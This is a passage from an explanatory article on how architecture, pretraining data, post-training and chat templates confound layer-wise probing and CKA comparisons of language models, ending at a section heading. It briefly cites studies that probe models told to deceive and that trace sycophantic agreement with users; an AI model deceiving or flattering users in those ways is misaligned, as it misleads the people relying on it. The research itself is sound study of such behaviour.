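# Separating the effects of architecture and post-training on language models' internal representations

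## Probes, layers and post-training

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it predicts the next word. These numbers are its internal representations. Researchers often study them by probing, which means training a small classifier on the numbers and checking whether it can recover some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. Probing studies often compare model families, groups of models released under one name such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and report that a property shows up earlier or more clearly in one family than in another. Such a difference could come from architecture, the design of the network, but it could also come from training data, which differs between families too, or from post-training. Post-training is the further training that turns a predictor of web text into an assistant, and most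 of the models people use have gone through it.

### From tokens to activations

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{block}_l(x_l)$$

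The running sum $x_l$ is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Inside the block, attention brings in information from earlier tokens as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations.

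Because models differ in how many layers they have, studies usually plot results against relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment in which Long and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "true" or "false" when told to be honest or to deceive. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and around layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The peaks are much closer in relative depth (0.44 and 0.50) than in layer number. However, relative depth is a convention, and the halfway layers of two networks may not serve comparable functions.

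State-space models handle earlier tokens differently. Gu and Dao introduced the best-known one in *Mamba* (2023), a network with no attention and no separate feed-forward blocks. Each Mamba layer carries a state of fixed size from token to token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) writes the update schematically as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

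Here $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ sets what the current token adds to it, $C_t$ sets what the layer reads out, and $D_t$ passes the input straight through. In Mamba the first three depend on the current token, so some tokens can clear the state while others leave it nearly intact. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes $A_t$ in Mamba-2 as a decay factor between 0 and 1, where a value of 0.9 keeps most of the old state. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token and can draw on any of them, whereas Mamba can draw on earlier tokens only through the state.

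Mamba layers, like transformer layers, add their output to a residual stream, so *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) can compare the two designs layer by layer. The comparison leaves out Mamba's state, which holds a compressed summary of the text so far, while the residual stream holds a vector for the current token. A property that a probe fails to find in Mamba's residual stream may therefore still be in the state.

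### Linear probes and their limits

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes $f_l(x)$ for the activation of a model $f$ at layer $l$ on input $x$. A linear probe maps that activation to a predicted label with one weighted sum per class:

$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(W f_l(x) + b)$$

The researcher runs labeled texts through the model, saves the activations, and fits the probe's $W$ and $b$ while keeping the model's weights fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out texts. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer, where a high point means that a linear classifier can accurately recover the property from that layer's activations.

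Such curves do not always rise or fall steadily. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover each input token from its own activation. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network. It then partly recovered before dropping again near the end.

A standard concern is that a probe may learn the task by itself, with little help from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an older language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the 45 used in their part-of-speech task, so a probe could do well only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.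 A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Both did about equally well on the real task, but the second probe could have got most of its accuracy from memorizing words.

Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. ELMo's first layer had higher raw accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is simply easier to read from the first layer. The same could be true of two model families, so a small gap in raw accuracy is weak evidence that one of them represents a property better.

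Controls of this kind work across architectures. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes on small transformers and Mamba models for three formal tasks, including tracking nested brackets. Accuracy reached 93.8% or more with real labels, but with shuffled labels it stayed at the baseline in every layer of both architectures. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for sentence-level properties. Another option is to probe a copy of the network with random weights, since even random features carry a surprising amount of decodable information. This baseline is especially useful for questions about architecture because the untrained copy has the same architecture but none of the training.

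Probe scores can also reflect patterns in the dataset. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used probes on Llama 3 models to rank passages from Augustine's sermons by how closely they paralleled a given passage in rhetoric. The ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.73 in the first layers to about 0.93 in the middle of the network. But parallel passages tend to be near each other, and a baseline that used only the distance between passages scored 0.98, so the rise is weak evidence that the models gradually work out rhetorical structure.

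A probe can also decode information that the model does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy in decoding a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap inside a single probe. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing features that both carried heavy weight in the probe and strongly affected the model's answer flipped up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing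 random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when they repeated the test with five random seeds (10.5% against 5.9%), but the order was the same each time.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether relations such as the one between a category and its members could be decoded, and whether the decoded directions controlled the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding accuracy but weak control. Comparing the two families by probe accuracy alone would have missed most of that difference.

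### What post-training optimizes

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, and it produces tuned models, including those released as "instruct" or "chat". A base model and its tuned version are a matched pair because they share an architecture and a pretraining run.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

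$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Training makes the example answers more likely, so the model learns to imitate them. When the examples show instructions and good responses, this is instruction tuning.

Preference optimization learns from comparisons. For each prompt there is a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, minimizes the average of

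$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference copy of the model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference.

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward $r$ may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a math answer is correct. Jiang and colleagues give the usual objective as

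$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term penalizes the model for giving answers probabilities that differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

All three objectives depend only on the model's outputs, so any change in its internal activations is a side effect. Only measurement can show how large that change is at each layer.

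The distinction between base and tuned models is also less clear than the names suggest. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, a stage that many developers now place between pretraining and post-training. Their mid-training mixtures, about 27 billion tokens each, combined web text, reasoning data and chat conversations. If a developer releases a model as "base" after a stage like this, comparing it with its tuned version would miss part of the effect of instruction data.

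### CKA and Procrustes distance

A probe tests one property at a time, whereas centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance compare whole sets of activations. Both start with the activations from one layer of each of two models, run on the same $n$ inputs. These form matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and the mean subtracted from every column. A good measure should not change when a layer's activations are rotated, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation and the network will compute the same thing.

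Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get around the problem by comparing how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. With dot products as the measure of similarity, this gives linear CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets have the same pairwise structure up to overall scale.

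Procrustes distance instead finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one set as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the definition and a closed form:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q} \|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values.

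Here is an example with four inputs and two-dimensional activations:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$Y$ is $X$ stretched along the first axis. The product $Y^\top X$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA is $20/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{68}) \approx 0.86$ and Procrustes distance is $\sqrt{4 + 10 - 12} \approx 1.41$. Rotating $Y$ by 90 degrees changes its rows to $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The nonzero entries of $Y^\top X$ move off the diagonal and one changes sign, but the squares of the entries still sum to 20 and the singular values are still 4 and 2. Both measures are therefore unchanged, while the row-by-row distance between $X$ and $Y$ rises from 1.41 to 3.74. A probe that distinguished the first two inputs by their first coordinate would fail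 on the rotated $Y$, though a newly trained one would succeed.

Scale affects Procrustes distance but not CKA. Doubling every number in $Y$ leaves CKA at 0.86 but raises Procrustes distance to 4.47, so a model with larger activations will look more distant by the Procrustes measure unless researchers normalize the activations first.

CKA can also change when the network's function does not. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that shifting some of the points far enough in one direction can sharply lower CKA, even when a linear classifier separates the points exactly as before. In the example, pushing the first point in a copy of $X$ far out along a third axis lowers CKA between $X$ and the copy from 1 toward 0.47, but the output is unchanged if the next layer's weights ignore that axis. With more inputs, the limit falls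 roughly in inverse proportion to their number. Similarly, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with each other whose output behavior stayed very similar.

High CKA doesn't prove that two representations are the same, either. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which deleting low-variance directions barely changed CKA but substantially lowered probe accuracy. This matters for language models because a few directions can dominate their activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured single activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and found that in models with such outliers, one or two directions can hold 50–90% of the variance at middle layers. CKA for these models mostly compares those directions. *How Perturbations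 Propagate* (2026) removes the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. Standard CKA also drifts toward 1, even for unrelated random data, when activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version.

### Architecture, pretraining or tuning

Long and colleagues found that probe accuracy peaked at a relative depth of 0.44 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, both instruction-tuned. The models differ in layer design, depth, width, pretraining data and tuning, and the two curves alone cannot show which of these caused the peaks to differ. Tuning is a plausible cause. Rizwan and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on how often a sentence's activations were closer to those of a paraphrase than to those of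 a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The base and tuned versions scored similarly up to about the middle of the network, after which the tuned versions improved faster.

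## How a tuning effect passes for an architecture effect

Take any measure, such as probe accuracy at one relative depth. Let $B_A$ and $B_B$ be its values in the base models of families A and B, and let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be its values in their tuned versions. The tuning effect in family A is $\tau_A = T_A - B_A$, the tuned value minus the base value, and $\tau_B$ is the same for family B. Then

$$T_A - T_B = (B_A - B_B) + (\tau_A - \tau_B)$$

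The gap between two tuned models is the gap between their base models plus the difference between their tuning effects. A study with only tuned models therefore recovers the base gap only if tuning changed both families by the same amount, whether large or small. More data on the tuned models can't show whether it did. Unequal effects can widen the base gap, shrink it, hide it or reverse it.

The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any number a study reports, including the layer where a probe does best, but it does not identify causes. If the inputs are the same, a tuning effect within one matched pair must come from post-training. A difference between two families' tuning effects is harder to explain, because developers use different post-training recipes and the same recipe might also affect two networks differently. To separate the effect of the recipe from that of the network, a researcher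 would have to apply the same post-training to both base models.

### A lead that disappears under tuning

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) probed matched pairs of models from three families for one piece of syntax. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Picking the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only for the first sentence. The test set has 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between the two types.

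The probes were logistic regressions that chose between the two names. Their input was the activations at the names and at the second verb, in five different combinations. Lu and colleagues tested each probe on a sentence they had left out of its training, and they reported the best accuracy across all layers and combinations:

| Matched pair | Base | Tuned | Tuning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.812 | 0.625 | −0.187 |
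| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.958 | 0.750 | −0.208 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.938 | 0.833 | −0.105 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.986 | 0.958 | −0.028 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.604 | 0.667 | +0.063 |

Llama-3.2-1B leads Gemma-4 E4B by 0.208 among the base models and trails it by 0.042 among the tuned ones. In the equation, this is

$$-0.042 = 0.208 + (-0.187 - 0.063)$$

In the base models, the Llama probe gets 39 of the 48 sentences right and the Gemma probe gets 29. Someone who probed only the tuned models would conclude instead that Gemma represents this structure slightly better, or that the two are about equal.

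A tuning effect can also be mistaken for an architecture effect. Qwen3-1.7B leads Llama-3.2-3B by only 0.028 among base models but by 0.208 among tuned ones. The additional 0.180 arises because tuning lowered Llama's score more than Qwen's.

These numbers are rough. Each sentence counts for 0.021 of a score, so the tuned Gemma leads the tuned Llama by only two sentences. Lu and colleagues trained the probes with three random seeds. At the layer and token combination with the best average, the tuned Llama scored 0.625 every time, while the tuned Gemma scored 0.646, 0.604 and 0.729, so Llama was ahead with one seed. The base Llama's lead over the base Gemma is more consistent, between 0.208 and 0.354. The study's bootstrap confidence intervals, which also account for the choice of sentences, are 0.23 to 0.42 wide for a single score.

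Taking the best of many probes also inflates the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 on this task, but the best of twenty independent guessing probes would average about 0.63 on 48 sentences. Both Gemma scores and the tuned Llama's 0.625 are close to that, so they do not show that tuning improved Gemma. The safest reading is that a probe can recover the structure from the base Llama but hardly from the other three models. This still supports the main point, because a study of only the tuned models would have missed a sizable difference between the base models.

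It is also unclear what the probes detected. Lu and colleagues retrained them while holding out every sentence with a given main verb. On the "promise" type, accuracy at the best layer fell by at least 0.3 in all the smaller models they checked, including both versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Much of the original accuracy on those sentences therefore came from recognizing particular verbs. Only Qwen3-14B Instruct, the largest model in the study, kept high accuracy on held-out verbs.

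### Tuning can move the layer

Claims about architecture often concern where in the network something happens, and tuning can change that too. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. They measured how much more often activations from a correctly answered sentence repaired a wrong answer than activations from a wrongly answered sentence did. In two base models, the most effective layer for patching was at or near the layer where the probe did best (layer 9 versus 7 in Llama-3.2-1B, layers 18–20 versus 18 in Qwen3-0.6B). In two tuned models, it was ten layers later than the probe's best layer (26 versus 16 in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, 27 versus 17 in Qwen3-14B Instruct).

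The gap of about ten layers that the study describes as a shift under instruction tuning is the distance between two different measures inside a tuned model. Measuring the effect of tuning requires comparing the same measure in the base and tuned versions of a model, and Qwen3-0.6B is the only model that Lu and colleagues patched in both versions. From its base version to its tuned version, the most effective patching layer moved six to eight layers later, and the best probe layer moved two layers earlier.

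Even the ten-layer distance depends on which probe is used. The patching result is for "promise" sentences, and the best probe for those sentences alone peaked at layer 19 in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which reduces the distance to seven layers. The patching also started at each model's best probe layer, so it could not have detected an earlier effective layer.

Still, shifts of this size matter. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so moving the probe peak by even two layers changes its relative depth by 0.07. The peaks that Long and colleagues found for truthful and deceptive answers in tuned Llama and Gemma models were only 0.06 apart. The Qwen pair shows that tuning can move a peak that far, although one small pair can't show that tuning caused that gap.

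### Architecture claims from tuned models alone

In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bouwens studied four instruction-tuned models using 215 prompts, about 13 for each of 16 task categories. Bouwens trained 128 probes, each on one layer of one model, to recover a prompt's category. Across the models, the probes could decode some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. Bouwens also reports "architecture-specific differences" in the late layers, including a drop in accuracy in Mistral-7B and more concentrated confidence in Llama-8B.

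Bouwens compares only broad early, middle and late phases, and claims no localized causal mechanism, for two reasons. First, with 16 categories, the study has an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models' rankings only if the true correlation is about 0.65 or higher. Second, the rankings depend on how the activations are prepared. The ranking from standardized activations, the default, correlates at only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and at 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to equal length.

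Even if Mistral's late drop is real, its cause is still unknown, because each of the four models has its own tuning effect. Tuning is an especially likely cause in the late layers, since the base and tuned versions that Rizwan and colleagues compared separated only after about the middle of the network. Architecture is not an obvious explanation for a difference between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same depth and width and very similar block designs.

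The data support the narrower claim that the late-layer differences are specific to these four models. Probing the base versions with the same prompts would show whether Mistral's drop was there before tuning. The pattern the models share needs the same check, because tuning can also make models from different families more alike.

### Tuning costs differ within one family

Results on factual recall suggest that the effect of tuning varies across models, which makes it risky to compare only tuned models. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked matched pairs of base and tuned models for the areas of 100 places. They sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and counted the most common answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. They gave the tuned models the same sentence-completion prompts as the base models, and also asked them through the chat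 interface.

With the completion prompts, Gemma 3 27B fell from 0.88 in its base version to 0.58 in its tuned version, while Gemma 2 27B fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Gemma 3, the newer model, leads by 0.16 among base models but trails by 0.06 among tuned ones, although both models come from the same developer and are the same size. The tuned models had nearly the same results through the chat interface (0.59 and 0.64), so the prompt format does not explain the drop.

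The figures are somewhat too high, because Khalil and Mourad chose the best wording for each model using the same 100 questions on which they scored it. But the two Gemma generations also differed when Khalil and Mourad ran their complete system on the official test, which covers six kinds of fact. Switching from base to tuned weights lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 0.085 and left Gemma 2 27B's unchanged.

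The direction of the effect also depends on the task. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026) reports that tuning roughly doubled Gemma 3 4B's score on a test of school math problems, from 0.38 to 0.76. The gains varied across model families, which the paper attributes to different amounts of math and code in the tuning recipes, so its main experiments compare base models. All of these are measurements of answers rather than activations, but they show that tuning changes behavior unequally, so it is risky to assume that it changes internal representations equally.

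### What base models leave open

Comparing base models removes the effects of tuning, so a claim about architecture needs at least that comparison. But it is not enough, because the base models of two families differ in much more than architecture.

Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-4 E4B are a good example. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 lists 42 layers for E4B and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. The card counts 4.5 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters as "effective" because the rest are in lookup tables that give every layer its own small vector for each token. The pretraining data included images, audio, and text in more than 140 languages. Most of the attention layers reach back only 512 tokens, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of five such layers to each layer that attends to the whole text.

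Llama-3.2-1B is smaller and was made differently. According to Meta's model card, which NVIDIA reprints, Meta cut down a larger network (pruning) and then used distillation to recover performance. During pretraining, the model learned both from text and by matching the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Some of what a probe finds in its activations may therefore reflect what those larger models had learned.

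The base gap of 0.208 between the two models could come from any of these factors. Even if architecture were the cause, the gap would not show which part of the design was responsible. The models' tokenizers may also split the same German or Chinese name into one token in one model and three in the other, so a probe that reads a single token's activation gets different parts of the word. Experiments that train different architectures on the same data can hold most of these factors fixed.

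A released base model may also have seen instruction data already, in a mid-training stage like the one Runwal and colleagues studied. Let $P$ be the value that a measure would have had after pretraining without such data, and let $m$ be the change the data caused before the developer released the base model. The base gap then splits in the same way as the tuned gap did:

$$B_A - B_B = (P_A - P_B) + (m_A - m_B)$$

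*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a clear case of base training that includes instruction data. Late in base training, the models go through a 100-billion-token mid-training stage. Its data include worked reasoning written by other models, as well as examples from Tülu 3, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning, and Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. The instruction data are meant "to prime models for instruction-tuning", according to the report.

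The Olmo team tested an intermediate version of this mixture with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its math score from 43.1 to 48.7, and scores rose in every other group of tests. Data meant for post-training can therefore change a model that its developer releases as "base". The experiment added both kinds of data together, so it can't show how much the instructions contributed. It also measured only the model's answers, not its internal representations.

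OLMo 2 is another such case. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the data pool for OLMo 2's mid-training. Outsiders can't check most model families because the developers don't publish their training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may include text written by other language models. Much of that text would come from tuned models, so a base model can pick up some of an assistant's style without being trained on an instruction dataset.

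Some developers do not release a base model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned versions of several families but had to leave out Microsoft's Phi-4, whose base version is unavailable because of safety concerns. Nobody outside the company can measure the effect of tuning on such a model, so a cross-family study that includes it cannot separate that effect from the effect of architecture.

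### Prompt format

Tuned models usually receive input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks where each turn begins and who is speaking, while base models usually receive plain text. A study that uses these different formats changes both the input and the weights, so the difference it finds combines the effects of both.

The chat template affects activations directly. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, a marker at the start of the prompt can change the activation of every later word. Markers added after the user's text can't affect the earlier words, but they change which token comes last. Many studies probe the last token, which is the end of the sentence in plain text but a marker that opens the model's reply in a chat template.

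Let $\phi_A$ be the change in family A's tuned model when its template is added, and measure everything else in plain text. The gap between two tuned models in their own templates is then

$$T_A^{\text{chat}} - T_B^{\text{chat}} = (B_A - B_B) + (\tau_A - \tau_B) + (\phi_A - \phi_B)$$

Families use different templates, so the last term may not be zero even when both models are in chat format.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured $\tau$ and $\phi$ separately in eight matched pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Maczan asked the models about themselves under three conditions: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with plain text, and the tuned model with its template. Another language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", and whether it claimed experience, as in "I feel".

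| Share of answers with | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The tuned weights account for 24 percentage points of the increase in disclaimers, and the template accounts for another 17. The weights also raised the rate of claims of experience by 9.5 points, but the template lowered it by 14. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss the increase from the weights and show only the net decrease.

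Maczan found a related pattern inside the networks. For each condition, Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations into a single point, then drew a line from the base model's point to the point for the tuned model with its template. The point for the tuned model with plain text lay between the two ends in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way along the line. By this measure, more of the movement came from the template than from the weights. But the activations came from answers the models generated, so they also reflect differences in the answers' wording. Maczan therefore treats the result only as supporting evidence.

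The wording of a prompt can matter even without a template. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, with and without an instruction in the prompt. In some cases, the instruction made truth decodable only at a later layer and lowered the probes' best accuracy. The weights were the same throughout, so a late peak in probe accuracy in one model family may come from the prompt rather than from architecture or tuning.

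The simplest way to match inputs is to give both versions the same plain text and probe the same words. A matched pair usually shares a tokenizer, so the tokens line up too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used identical prompts, test items and metrics for the base and tuned versions of each model, which left post-training as the only difference. Plain text also helps in comparisons across families. *LLM DNA* (2025) predicted which models were related from their responses, and its predictions were 1–3% more accurate when tuned models received prompts without their templates.

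Giving both versions the chat template is less reliable, because a base model may never have seen the template's special markers. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The researchers therefore compared the base model on plain prompts with the tuned model on chat prompts, which they acknowledge mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template. They suggest giving the base model a few worked examples in a matching question-and-answer format instead.

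Base models can also differ in how they handle the markers. The Olmo team tried mid-training a model on chat data that included the special markers, and the model then kept producing them in its answers. Its score on school math problems fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46. The team removed the template from Olmo 3's mid-training data, but other developers may have kept templates in theirs.

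Tuned models rarely receive plain text in use, so results from plain text may miss part of what post-training does in a deployed assistant. But the chat template is not always the better setting, even for tasks. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template to the same 200 math questions lowered accuracy in all six models tested.

When the chat setting matters, an extra condition can narrow down the cause. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B comes to agree with a user's stated opinion. The base model had no chat template, so its prompts were plain completions with slightly different wording. To rule out wording as an explanation for the remaining difference, the researchers also ran the tuned model with its template but with the base model's wording. They found that the mechanism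 already existed in the base model. Post-training had barely changed the parts that retrieve the answer, but had strengthened those that carry the user's opinion. Only the tuned model used a template, so separating the template's effect from that of the weights would require another run of the tuned model in plain text.

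## Base and tuned activations compared layer by layer

Researchers can measure the effect of post-training by running the same texts through a base model and its post-trained version and comparing the activations at each layer. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) cites a 2020 study of BERT and other early language models by Wu and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning affects later layers more strongly. Fine-tuning then usually meant training a model for a single task, whereas instruction tuning covers many. Newer studies also find changes in late layers, but the size of these changes depends on the model family, the measure and the input texts.

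### Similarity to single-task models

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, compared a base model and its tuned version indirectly, using models trained on single tasks as reference points. They trained Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on more than 60 language tasks at once, including translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. They also trained separate copies of the base model on one task each. For each task, they took the activations at the last token of the instructions and used CKA to compare the single-task copy with both the base model and the multi-task model. A high score suggests that a model represents the task's inputs much as the single-task copy does.

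The base model was very similar to the specialists in the early layers, and the similarity generally fell with depth. It stayed high for tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection but was low for translation and summarization. The multi-task model showed a different pattern, so the researchers divided its layers into three groups. In layers 1–9, it was less similar to many of the specialists than the base model was. They call these layers "shared" because they infer that training on many tasks made the representations more general. In layers 10–15, the "transition" layers, the multi-task model became very similar to all the specialists. It remained similar to them, though less so, in layers 16–32, the "refinement" layers.

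Zhao, Ziser and Cohen conclude that the largest changes happen in the middle layers. This seems to conflict with the older finding about late layers, but their CKA scores show where the tuned model comes to resemble a specialist, which may not be where it differs most from its base. Other measurements support a change starting around layer 10. From that layer on, it took more dimensions to capture 99% of the variance in the tuned model's activations than in the base model's, and the tuned model's activations formed clearer clusters by task.

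The evidence for the shared layers is weaker. The multi-task model trained for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for up to 10,000, so the specialists may have stayed close to the base model in early layers because they trained for less time. The study also tuned only one base model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Full fine-tuning could change the layers differently.

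### Direct comparisons after supervised fine-tuning

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and tuned activations in Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because each includes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimization or reinforcement learning. In most other families they surveyed, the released tuned models combine several methods, so comparing them with the base model would mix the methods' effects. For OLMo 2, the measured effect may still be incomplete because the mid-training data already included the Flan instruction dataset.

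The researchers averaged each input's activations over all its tokens, then computed CKA across 1,000 inputs. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA between the base and tuned models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer.

They also measured the distance between the average base activation and the average tuned activation. In a 40-layer model, this distance stayed below 1 for the first 35 layers and rose above 12 in the last five. CKA can't detect this shift because it subtracts the mean from both sets of activations, so the distance is additional evidence of late change. However, some of the rise may reflect scale, because both versions' activations become much larger in the last fifth of the network.

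A CKA of 0.98 sounds as if the two models are nearly identical, but it leaves room for a substantial change. Suppose that a base model's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with 83% of the variance in the first and 17% in the second. If tuning erased the second direction and left the first alone, CKA would be

$$\frac{0.83}{\sqrt{0.83^2 + 0.17^2}} \approx 0.98$$

If only the second direction encoded a property, the accuracy of a probe for that property would fall to chance. CKA gives one number for everything that varies between inputs, so it can't show which property changed or whether any property became harder to decode.

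Standard CKA tends to give scores that are too high with only 1,000 inputs and thousands of dimensions, so these scores may be inflated. The high scores up to layer 56 therefore don't prove that tuning left those layers unchanged. The drop in the last eight layers is more informative, since it appears with the same measure and the same number of inputs.

In both the base and tuned models, the activations spread over a fairly stable number of dimensions through the middle of the network and then concentrated in far fewer in the last fifth, so tuning did not create this pattern. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer of OLMo2-32B. Accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before falling to 52% at the last layer. The late layers therefore turn the network's activations into a specific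 prediction, so tuning could plausibly have a visible effect there.

### The most changed layers may not matter most

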